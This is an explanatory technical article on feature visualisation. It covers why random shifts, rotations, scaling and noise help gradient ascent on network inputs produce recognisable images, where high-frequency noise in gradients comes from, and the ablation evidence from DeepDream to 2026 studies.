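# Why random input transformations regularise gradient ascent on neural network inputs

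## What is gradient ascent on an input, and which random transformations are applied?

Activation maximisation is an interpretability method for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that raises the chosen part's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the image may show what the part detects, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's face. Google engineers used the method in 2015 to make the swirling "DeepDream" pictures.

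Plain gradient ascent on an input image mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the network strongly but looks meaningless to a person. A common remedy is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels before each gradient step, and often to rotate and resize it slightly as well. Recognisable structure then appears far more often.

Researchers could instead search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the part most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, prefer optimisation because it separates what causes an activation from what often appears alongside the cause in photographs. Optimisation can also expose a mistake in what a network has learned. When Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, made images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, possibly because every dumbbell in the training photographs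 had an arm holding it.

### How a convolutional network reads an image

A network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolution lays a small grid of weights, called a filter, over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. The output is a map, called a channel, with one number for each filter position, which is high where the patch resembles the filter. A layer typically has hundreds of channels. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so later channels can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

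The filter's stride is the number of pixels it moves at each step, which can be more than one. Pooling, which replaces each small window of values with their maximum or average, also usually has a stride above one. Multiplying the strides of successive layers gives the total stride. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, list the totals for AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier: 4 pixels after the first convolution, 8 after the first pooling, 16 after the second and 32 after the last. VGG-VD-16, a later network whose small filters move one pixel at a time, also reaches a total stride of 32, entirely through pooling.

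A deep layer therefore samples the image at fixed, regularly spaced positions, called the sampling grid. If the total stride is 32 and the image moves by 32 pixels, the same activations appear one position over, apart from edge effects. If the image moves by only 5 pixels, the filters and windows land on different pixels and the activations change.

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky has almost only low frequencies. A chequerboard with squares one pixel wide has the highest frequency a pixel image can hold.

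### The ascent and its objectives

Let x be the image, written as one long list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the activation to raise. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list of the same length as x. Each entry gives the rate at which f would rise if that one pixel became brighter. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards from the chosen activation, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Training uses the same machinery to get gradients for the weights; here the weights are constants and the pixels are the variables. One step of the ascent is

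x ← x + η ∇f(x)

where η is a small step size. Then the gradient is computed afresh at the new image, and so on.

The simplest case is a single filter w applied at one position, so that f(x) = w · x. The gradient is w for every image, so each step adds a small multiple of w and the image gradually comes to look like the filter. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current image and f has many local maxima, so the result depends on the starting image and the path of the ascent. Pixel values also need a limit because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, increasing the contrast is enough to raise the activations in a network without normalisation layers.

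The choice of f decides what the image is a picture of. Write a(i, j, c) for the activation of channel c at row i and column j of some layer. The usual choices are these:

- The neuron objective is a(i, j, c) for one fixed position.
- The channel objective is the sum or average of a(i, j, c) over all positions.
- The DeepDream objective is the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer, which strengthens whatever the layer already detects in the image.
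- A class score is the network's output for one category, such as "banana".

According to *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for the open-source visualisation library Lucent, maximising a neuron, by default the one at the centre of the map, should produce one instance of the pattern, while maximising a channel should repeat it across the image. A class objective can maximise either the logit, which is the network's raw score for the class, or the probability that the softmax function computes from the logits. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, though Olah and colleagues allow that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

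### One step with a random transformation

Now let T be a transformation of the image, say a shift by 3 pixels to the left and 7 up. A step of the modified ascent goes like this:

1. Draw T at random from a chosen set.
2. Apply it to the current image, run the network on the result and compute f(Tx).
3. Backpropagate from f through the network and then through T as well, which gives a gradient for the pixels of x.
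4. Add η times that gradient to x, and throw T away.

The image that the researcher keeps is always x, in its original position. The transformed copy exists only for the length of a step.

Google's DeepDream notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, contains one of the simplest versions of gradient ascent with random transformations. At each step, the code picks random horizontal and vertical offsets between −32 and 32 pixels and shifts the image by them, wrapping pixels that leave one side around to the other. It runs the network forwards and backwards to compute the gradient, adds the gradient to the shifted image, and shifts the image back. The code also divides each gradient by its average size, so that every step changes pixel values by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

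Over many steps, this procedure climbs a different function from f. The averaged objective is

F(x) = E[f(Tx)]

where E stands for the average over the random choice of T. An image scores well on F only if its transformed copies score well on f, taken together.

The gradient of F follows in a few lines when T is linear, meaning that each pixel of Tx is a fixed weighted sum of pixels of x. Shifts, crops and padding with zeros are all linear in this sense. So are rotation and scaling with ordinary interpolation: they move coordinates about, but for any given angle and scale factor each new pixel is a weighted sum of a few old ones. T is then a matrix. Change x by a small amount δ:

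f(T(x + δ)) = f(Tx + Tδ) ≈ f(Tx) + ∇f(Tx) · Tδ = f(Tx) + (Tᵀ∇f(Tx)) · δ

Here Tᵀ is the transpose of T, the matrix with rows and columns swapped. The gradient with respect to x is whatever multiplies δ, so for one fixed T it is Tᵀ∇f(Tx). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which gives the averaged gradient:

∇F(x) = E[Tᵀ ∇f(Tx)]

The method transforms the image, takes the network's gradient at the transformed image, maps that gradient back to the original image's coordinates, and averages over transformations.

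Tᵀ carries the gradient back to the original image, and for a shift it is just the opposite shift. Rolling a row of four pixels (a, b, c, d) one place to the right gives (d, a, b, c). The third pixel of the rolled row holds b, which is second in the original row, so if the gradient at the rolled row is (0, 0, 5, 0), rolling it back correctly gives (0, 5, 0, 0). This is why the DeepDream code can add the gradient first and roll back afterwards. With interpolation, the transpose is no longer the exact inverse of the transformation. If a pixel of the rotated image is 0.7 of one original pixel plus 0.3 of its neighbour, a gradient of 10 at the new pixel contributes 7 to the first and 3 to the second.

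Adding noise is another such transformation. Here Tx = x + ε, where ε is a random vector that does not depend on x. The gradient therefore does not have to be mapped back to the coordinates of x, and the averaged gradient is E[∇f(x + ε)].

In practice, each step estimates the average from one random T instead of computing it in full. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and the errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps. This is stochastic gradient ascent, and it uses the same approximation as training, which estimates a gradient from a few examples at a time. The steps match the gradient of F exactly, on average, only under the plain update rule. DeepDream divides by the gradient's size, so an offset with a weak gradient counts as much as one with a strong gradient. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each coordinate by its recent history, also distorts the average somewhat.

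How much jitter changes f depends on the objective. Under a neuron objective, the unit's position is fixed while jitter shifts the image, so the pattern has to activate the unit from a range of positions. The channel objective already averages over positions, so shifting the image by a whole multiple of the total stride barely changes it. For this objective, jitter mainly changes how the image lines up with the sampling grid.

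### From jitter to the full set

Gradient ascent on an input predates the random transformations. Olah and colleagues credit the core idea to Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and Mahendran and Vedaldi point to similar work on much earlier networks. Random shifts, or jitter, came with Google's work in the summer of 2015. The *Inceptionism* post of 18 June describes nudging noise towards "banana". Mordvintsev and colleagues report that this "doesn't work very well" by itself, but does work when the image is constrained to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. The post doesn't mention jitter. Jitter appeared in the code whose release Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) announced in *DeepDream* on 1 July. The notebook lists "offset image by a random jitter" as the first of three tricks that its makers found useful. The others are normalising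 the step and working through several image sizes from small to large. By default there are four sizes, each 1.4 times the last, with ten steps at each. The notebook doesn't explain why jitter should help.

Mahendran and Vedaldi expressed jitter mathematically in April 2016. They treat it as a regulariser, which steers an optimisation towards more plausible solutions, and call it implicit because it adds no penalty term. Their objective contains an expectation over horizontal and vertical shifts, drawn uniformly from zero up to a chosen limit. Each iteration samples a new shift instead of computing the expectation. The expectation is the averaged objective F with T restricted to shifts, and with the sign reversed because they minimise a loss. They crop the shifted image, whereas DeepDream wraps it round. They also add two explicit penalties, one on extreme pixel values and one on differences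 between neighbouring pixels. They ran 300 iterations. For a related task, reconstructing an image from its activations, they then ran 50 more without jitter at a tenth of the learning rate, which made the reconstruction slightly more accurate without changing its look.

The fullest version, and the one that later work tends to copy, is in the 2017 article. Olah and colleagues call the idea transformation robustness: find an image that still activates the target when someone alters it slightly. Their network was GoogLeNet, a Google classifier also known as InceptionV1. Unless a caption noted otherwise, every step of the optimisation applied the following, in this order:

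1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding away.

Each run used 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Five scale factors and eleven rotation angles make 55 combinations, so each combination came up about 47 times, nearly always with different shifts.

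The ascent also adjusted the coefficients of a colour-decorrelated Fourier basis rather than the pixels themselves. A Fourier basis describes an image as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, and Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so under this scaling a step of a given size changes broad structure much more than fine detail. They also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training images and optimised three mixtures that vary independently. These changes are a form of preconditioning, which alters the path of the ascent but not the objective.

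Random transformations and the Fourier basis with colour decorrelation both work against fine noise, which makes the published pictures harder to interpret. Lucid, the library behind the article, comes with a notebook that reproduces some of the article's results. The code for plain ascent has no transformations and explicitly turns off the Fourier basis and colour decorrelation. The code for ascent with jitter, scaling and rotation does not turn them off, so the difference between the two results probably reflects both changes.

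### Later use

Variants of the recipe are still in use. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images optimised to raise the predicted response of a region of the human brain. The optimisation ran for 2,500 iterations in the Fourier domain, with rotations of up to 5 degrees, scale factors from 0.95 to 1.05 and two random crops. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. They optimised the compressed code that the generator decodes into a picture, jittering the code by 1 unit, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and scaling it by up to 1.1. The Lucid notebook uses the same three values on pixels.

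Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) departed furthest from the 2017 settings in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dropping rotation and deliberate rescaling but keeping shifts and noise. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes both text and images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's internal activations at some layer and subtracted the average activations for a hundred other words. Then they optimised an image until the activations it produced at that layer pointed in the same direction. The objective f is the cosine similarity between the two, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths.

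Wybitul and colleagues start with a uniform grey image of 448 by 448 pixels. Before the model receives it, the code shifts it by up to 56 pixels in each direction, an eighth of its width, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Both settings are large compared with those in older recipes. Each step averages the gradient over eight copies of the image with independent shifts and noise, whereas DeepDream used one sample. A run lasts 600 steps of stochastic gradient descent. Instead of using a Fourier basis, they represent the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels up to the full size, and optimise them all together. They took the whole scheme from research on adversarial attacks because, they say, unconstrained optimisation can find patterns that exploit quirks of one model.

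To check that this had not happened, Wybitul and colleagues showed the finished images to a different model, GPT-5, and asked what was in them. For images made at the first of Gemma's 34 layers, GPT-5 named the right animal more than half the time when told the answer was an animal, and about 45% of the time without that hint. It recognised seasons and activities about as often or more often with a hint, but mostly failed without one. It almost never recognised images made at layers 15 and 20, whereas a second model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such gap. Some images contain the written word and no picture of the thing, and Wybitul and colleagues concede that many would not be easy for a person to recognise. Their follow-up experiments varied the model and the way of pooling activations across the image, but not the shifts or the noise, so they don't show how much the shifts and noise contributed.

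That difficulty recurs throughout the history. DeepDream combined jitter with several image sizes, Mahendran and Vedaldi with a penalty on rough images, the 2017 article with a Fourier basis, and the 2026 study with components at many resolutions. Each of these techniques favours broad structure on its own, and it is fairly easy to see why. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels will give a smoother image.

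The effect of random transformations is harder to explain. E[f(Tx)] has no term for smoothness or resemblance to natural images. A whole-pixel shift with wrap-around does not remove any noise from the copy the network receives, because it leaves the strength of every spatial frequency unchanged and moves only the peaks and troughs. If jitter suppresses high frequencies, it must do so through the network, because of how gradients taken at different offsets add up, because different images score well on F than on f, or because the ascent takes another route among the many maxima. An explanation must also cover why a dog's face tends to appear rather than a grey blur, which would also be free of noise.

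## Why does ascent without transformations produce high-frequency noise?

Plain ascent gives a noisy image even with a carefully tuned step size. In a long run, some of what the neuron detects appears, but noise still dominates the image. Olah and colleagues reported this in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and wrote that they did not "fully understand" where the noise comes from. They pointed to strided convolutions and pooling, which put high-frequency patterns into the gradient, as a possible source. They also said the noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, carefully chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

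Strides and pooling windows are part of the architecture and shape the gradient even before training, whereas adversarial patterns work because of what the network has learned. A cleaner gradient would remove the noise that comes from the architecture, but ascent could still find adversarial patterns, because they really do raise the activation.

### How a stride leaves a pattern in the gradient

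If a filter with three weights, w₀, w₁ and w₂, moves along a row of pixels two at a time, its first output depends on pixels 0, 1 and 2, its second on pixels 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Away from the ends of the row, every even pixel therefore affects two outputs and every odd pixel only one.

Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. If g₀ and g₁ are the gradients at the first two outputs, pixel 1 receives w₁g₀, pixel 2 receives w₂g₀ + w₀g₁, and pixel 3 receives w₁g₁. This operation, a transposed convolution, spreads each output's gradient over a window of inputs and adds the contributions where windows overlap. If all the weights and output gradients equal 1, the pixel gradients alternate between 1 and 2.

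In two dimensions the counts multiply. A pixel in an even row and an even column lies in four windows, a pixel with only one even coordinate lies in two, and the rest lie in one:

```
4 2 4 2
2 1 2 1
4 2 4 2
2 1 2 1
```

Image generators use transposed convolutions in the forward pass to turn a small feature map into a large image. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the chequerboard patterns in generated images to uneven overlap in these convolutions, and points out that the same patterns can appear in the gradient of a strided convolution.

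Larger filters even out the number of windows that cover each pixel. A filter of size 7 with stride 2 covers each pixel three or four times along a row. If the filter size is a multiple of the stride, every pixel is covered equally often, but a pattern can remain because the weights differ. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with stride 2 and weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel meets one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 at the other three. An extreme case is the single-pixel filter with stride 2, which appears in two widely used classifiers, ResNet34 and ResNet50. A layer of such filters uses a quarter of its input positions and sends no gradient to the others (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

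Real networks stack several of these layers. Two layers with stride 2 and filter size 3 give pixel gradients of 3, 2, 3, 1 along a row, repeating every four pixels. In two dimensions, the largest gradient is nine times the smallest. Strides in deeper layers produce coarser patterns, so the artefacts aren't all at the highest frequency. Odena and colleagues note that stacked layers could in principle cancel each other's patterns, but in practice they often compound them.

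Evidence from generative adversarial networks also suggests that a pattern in the gradient gets into the image. In these systems, one network learns to make images by following the gradient of a second network, which scores them. Odena and colleagues used a generator with no bias for or against chequerboards. The generated images had a strong two-pixel pattern when the scoring network's first layer had stride 2, but only a very mild one when it had stride 1.

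### Why max pooling adds a less regular pattern

In 2 by 2 max pooling, small changes to the three smaller values don't affect the output, so the largest value gets the whole gradient and the other three get zero. Average pooling gives each of the four values a quarter of the gradient.

Suppose a gradient of 1 arrives at every pooling window. Average pooling passes back 0.25 to each of the window's four pixels. Max pooling passes back 1 to a single pixel in each window and 0 to the others. The mean is the same, but with max pooling three quarters of the energy (the sum of the squared values) lies in differences between pixels of the same window.

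The position of the largest value varies from one max-pooling window to the next, and it can change when the image changes. A convolution's weights, by contrast, are constants in the gradient. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) distinguishes convolutions in this way from max pooling and ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. So a strided convolution tends to leave a regular lattice, while max pooling leaves an irregular speckle. Odena and colleagues saw both in DeepDream pictures and attributed the less organised pattern to max pooling.

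Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) linked pooling to aliasing in *Geodesics of learned representations*, while studying a different problem. They computed a sequence of images leading from one picture to a slightly shifted, rotated or enlarged copy, by the shortest path through the activations of a VGG network's third pooling layer. Instead of smooth motion, they got double exposures and aliasing, which is the false pattern that appears when a sampling grid is too coarse for the detail it samples. The network's convolutions all have stride 1, so only pooling lowers the resolution, and they attributed the artefacts to pooling. Keeping only every second value without aliasing requires first blurring away whatever repeats more often than once in four pixels, and taking a maximum over 2 by 2 windows does not do that. When they replaced the maximum with an operation that squares the values, blurs them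 over 6 by 6 pixels and takes the square root, most of the artefacts disappeared.

### Measurements of the gradient

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much high-frequency content each layer adds to saliency maps, which use the gradient of a classifier's output to show which pixels of a photograph affect its decision. Activation maximisation follows the same kind of gradient, though its input is not usually a photograph.

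They took the Fourier transform of each gradient map, averaged the strength of each spatial frequency over all directions and 1,000 images, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. The flatter the line, the more fine detail in the gradient maps. They then tracked the slope backwards through ResNet50, layer by layer.

The slope flattened sharply at each max-pooling layer and changed little between them. A ResNet50 with random weights gave a similar curve. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the high-frequency content fell clearly, although a small upturn remained at the highest frequencies. They suspect that striding caused the upturn.

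The jumps should be interpreted cautiously because the gradient map changes size at each pooling layer and, as Muzellec and colleagues warn, the slopes of maps of different sizes are not comparable. Comparing the trained and untrained networks at the same layer avoids this problem and gives good evidence that architecture alone can make a gradient noisy. The comparison is weaker evidence that training adds no noise, since the two networks could have equally noisy gradients for partly different reasons.

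VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so the effect of pooling is easier to see. The convolutions smoothed the gradient within each block, and the next max-pooling layer added high-frequency content back. Average pooling left even less high-frequency content than the convolutions did. Max pooling with stride 1 added less high-frequency content than with stride 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. The speckle therefore seems to come from the combination of taking a maximum and skipping positions.

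A strided convolution does not always leave a visible pattern, though. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) reports that a small network's image reconstructions had chequerboard patterns until convolutions of stride 2 replaced max pooling. The number of inference steps during training also changed, so the new convolutions may not fully explain the improvement.

Muzellec and colleagues then asked whether the high frequencies in the gradient carry any information. A gradient should predict how the output responds to a small change ε in the image:

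f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · ε

Muzellec and colleagues removed all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient, lowered the cut-off in stages from 224 to 5 cycles per image, and measured the error of this prediction. Even heavy filtering left the error close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy did much worse. The result also held for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another. For both networks, the zero and shuffled gradients gave about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

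That conclusion is too strong for activation maximisation. A gradient without high frequencies predicts no change when ε is a high-frequency pattern, so the result of the test depends on the choice of ε. Ascent always uses ε = η∇f(x), which contains every high frequency in the gradient. A filtered gradient could therefore predict well for most changes and still fail for the ones ascent makes.

Filtering helped some architectures more than others. Muzellec and colleagues measured each saliency map's faithfulness as the class probability as the map's top-ranked pixels are added to a blank image, minus the probability as they are removed from the original. For the plain gradient, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 on ResNet50 and from −0.01 to 0.06 on ConvNeXt, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 on the vision transformer. Muzellec and colleagues attributed the transformer's small gain to its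 smoother gradients and lack of pooling.

Transformers, however, also process images on a grid. Cutting an image into separate patches amounts to a convolution whose stride equals its filter size. Each pixel lies in exactly one patch, but the weights applied to it depend on its position in that patch, so the gradient can still repeat from patch to patch. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a distinct source of aliasing. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports fine texture in the gradients of Swin, a transformer that works within local windows. The texture was observed to align with the windows, but the effect was not measured.

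### Why a rough gradient need not mean a high-scoring pattern

A gradient gives the slope of f at one image, but a pattern's score depends on the value of f once the pattern is fully formed, perhaps hundreds of steps later. The slope can be a poor predictor of that value, and max pooling is the clearest example.

Suppose a max-pooling window holds the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.49. The whole gradient goes to the first value because it is the largest. A step that raises it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but raising all four values by 0.1 would give the same output and a smooth patch. After the step, the first value exceeds the others by more than before, so it receives the whole gradient again at the next step. An accidental difference of 0.01 grows into a bright speck. In a deep network, the values in a window come from overlapping filters, which complicates the process, but the same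 effect can occur.

Uneven coverage from a stride slightly favours images that repeat the same uneven pattern. Take the 3 by 3 filter with equal weights, and compare images of the same total energy, so that extra contrast can't raise the score. The highest-scoring image repeats the 4, 2, 2, 1 pattern of the gradient, and a uniform image scores 90% as much. The chequerboard therefore adds only about a ninth to the uniform image's score, and only while it lines up with the sampling grid. Jitter might help by disrupting that alignment.

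A network can also learn to be sensitive to high-frequency patterns. If training has produced a filter with weights 1 and −1, a uniform image scores zero and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel scores in proportion to its contrast. Smoothing the gradient might keep the ascent away from this pattern for a while, but the pattern would still score highest. Adversarial examples show that trained networks have sensitivities like this, because the networks' answers change when researchers feed them the patterns.

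### Why networks learn to respond to fine patterns

Adversarial patterns for convolutional networks tend to have much of their energy in the high frequencies. One explanation is that some fine detail in the data helps to tell photographs apart, so a network that uses it classifies better. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* that the architecture also contributes by affecting which useful features a network learns.

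Their argument starts from the fact that a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so shrinking the filter spreads its response into higher frequencies. Caro and colleagues trained networks on small greyscale photographs with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, and found that the share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights fell as the filters grew. Sharing the same filter across all positions also contributed, since networks with equally small filters but separate weights at each position showed less bias toward high frequencies.

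They also hid a faint signal in each training and test image that revealed its class, and varied the signal's frequency. The networks were linear, with no activation functions. With a low-frequency signal, all of them reached 100% accuracy or close to it. Adding a high-frequency signal raised the accuracy of a deep network with small shared filters from 42.5% to 98.5%, but that of one with filters as large as the image only from 40.1% to 41.0%, and that of one with small unshared filters from 42.2% to 54.7%. A network with small shared filters is evidently very good at finding and using fine patterns.

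The bias towards high frequencies also depends on the data. It largely disappeared on sets of handwritten digits and simple clothing pictures, which hold little useful fine detail. On ImageNet, the large collection of photographs used to train most of the networks discussed here, adversarial patterns for purely convolutional networks had more high-frequency energy than those for vision transformers. An earlier version of the work, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), notes that moving away from small convolutions lowered the frequency of the attacks but not the overall vulnerability.

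So the architecture can contribute to the noise both directly, through its effect on the gradient, and indirectly, through what the network learns. It may also contribute in a third way, because the gradients that train the early filters pass back through the same strides. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) argues that this affects the learned weights.

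### Attempts to divide the blame

Herdt and colleagues came fairly close to the ideal experiment, which would change a network's architecture while keeping the function it computes. They replaced each strided convolution after the first with two convolutions of stride 1 and a smooth shrinking step between them, and trained only these new parts to reproduce the old layer's outputs. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, while the total variation of its gradients, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values, fell by 8.2%. Across four networks, the reduction in total variation ranged from 8.2% to 16.9%.

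If two networks behave almost identically and one has a gradient 8 to 17% less rough, that much of the other's roughness came from its strides rather than from anything it had learned. The architecture's total share is probably larger, because Herdt and colleagues left the first strided convolution in place, their method does not change max pooling, and they measured gradients at hidden layers rather than at the pixels.

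In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute the noise mainly to the function the network computes. They argue that a noisy gradient reflects a real reliance on high-frequency information, and that the sharp corner in ReLU is a root cause. They trained sets of small convolutional networks that differed only in how far they rounded off this corner. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average spatial frequency of the gradient was 0.390 with ordinary ReLU and 0.202 with a smooth version, in arbitrary units. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations during training, made the high frequencies much stronger. When training ran without an accuracy limit, the networks with smoother activations were less accurate, which fits the idea that the fine detail was useful.

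Smoothing ReLU changes both the backward pass and what the network learns, so the experiment doesn't show which change halved the frequency. The result also doesn't fully extend to transformers. A vision transformer with ReLU had a slightly lower average frequency than one with the smoother GELU, the opposite of the prediction.

Mehrpanah and colleagues think filtering distorts the network's behaviour, whereas Muzellec and colleagues regard it as a repair. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so every speck in it is a true slope of the function. The dispute is therefore only about whether following that slope leads to a much higher activation or just to a speck that a smooth patch could have replaced.

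Two other results suggest that each side has part of the answer. Training alone can make gradients more stable. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), after tiny changes to the image, the gradient of a standard ResNet50 has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 for networks trained to resist adversarial patterns. Pooling is associated with how networks handle noisy images, as well as with differences in their gradients. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,174 trained models and found that average pooling and larger first-layer filters were associated with better accuracy on images with added pixel noise. It is still uncertain whether gradient noise encodes learned features or comes from the method, according to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025).

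Muzellec, Herdt, Mehrpanah and their colleagues all measured gradients at ordinary images, but not how much of the noise in an image produced by ascent raises the activation and how much is incidental. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives a hint. It describes images optimised through V-JEPA 2, a video model, to raise the predicted response of a face-selective region of the human brain. When the ascent could change colours freely, it produced a recognisable face under fine pink and teal texture. Restricting the image to greyscale prevented the texture, which the paper attributes to adversarial directions in the model's features. V-JEPA 2 is a vision transformer without max pooling, so the lock-in of specks cannot be the cause, although the model's patch grid might contribute.

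## How much do the transformations change the image?

An ablation tests a transformation's effect by comparing images made with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Clean ablations are rare, because most published ones change several things at once and show a single image for each version, so the reader has to judge the difference by eye. They leave little doubt that random transformations together make a large difference, but it is much less clear how much of that difference comes from jitter.

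### Buildings out of noise

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, optimised an image to match the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". They used CLIP, a family of models that convert both images and texts into vectors. Training brings the vector of a picture close to the vector of its caption, so the objective was the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text's. They made four versions:

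1. Plain ascent on the pixels gave nothing but noise.
2. Adding random noise to the pixels during the ascent gave a glimpse of structure, but the picture still looked like noise.
3. Adding jitter as well gave recognisable shapes of Cambridge buildings.
4. Building the image as a sum of components at every resolution, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, gave a fully recognisable view.

The buildings first appear in the version that adds jitter. But each version keeps the previous additions, so the series doesn't show whether jitter would have produced the buildings without the noise. The series also lacks a version with all the resolutions and no transformations. If the resolutions had been added first, jitter might have changed the image less.

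The shifts don't have to be large. In a separate experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan made eight images from ImageNet classifiers with shifts of at most 5 pixels, and two commercial AI models recognised all eight. They also used heavy pixel noise and optimised each image for all the resolutions and seven classifiers at once, so the shifts were far from the only regulariser.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) develops the same ingredients into a method for making pictures from text without training an image generator. A run updates the image 100 times. Each update averages the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A run therefore uses 3,200 transformed copies, somewhat more than the 2,560 in the 2017 recipe.

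Fort and Whitaker call the shifts and noise "crucial", but add that they work only in combination with the multi-resolution image. In their ablation, plain ascent gives an adversarial pattern. Adding shifts, noise and a three-model ensemble gives some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the multiple resolutions then gives a natural-looking picture. This supports their claim that the transformations are not enough on their own. It is harder to tell whether they are necessary, because none of the three pictures uses the resolutions without the transformations. The ensemble may also account for some of the structure in the second picture, though probably not much, since Fort and Whitaker found that using three models instead of one improved the results only marginally.

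They also measured the spectrum of a finished image. Its power fell roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, as it does in photographs. This result is for the complete method, and we can't tell how much of it is due to the shifts and noise without the spectrum of the middle picture.

All three CLIP models were vision transformers, so max pooling can't be the only problem that shifts help to solve. Fort and Whitaker report that other architectures work about as well, but they found no obvious reason why some CLIP models made particularly bad pictures. The transformations alone will not explain that difference.

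Shifting can also affect the composition. Fort and Whitaker optimise a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels, feed the models a 224 by 224 window at a random position, and keep the middle of the canvas as the finished picture. A pixel at the centre lies in every window, but a pixel in the corner of the finished picture lies in only about a quarter of them. The ascent therefore updates the centre more often than the edges, which may favour a single central subject.

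### Scores with and without crops

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) gives quantitative results for an ablation. Its method, MACO, modifies the Fourier basis of the 2017 article. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average over natural photographs and lets the ascent change only the phases, which determine where each wave's peaks fall.

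At each of 256 steps, MACO adds noise of up to 0.1 to the pixels and gives the network a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, enlarged to full size. A transparency mask then fades the parts of the finished image that the ascent hardly changed. Fel and colleagues removed these components one after another while maximising class logits in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They also removed them from the unmodified Fourier basis, but all at once.

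They used two measures of how natural the images looked, and lower scores are better on both. The plausibility distance measures how far an image is from photographs of its class in a network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs, using features from an Inception classifier.

| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
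|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier basis with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier basis without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Dropping the crops worsened the FID by 91 points, and then dropping the noise worsened it by another 25. The order of removal matters here too. A crop both shifts and enlarges the image, so the shifts could account for most of the 91 points or very few.

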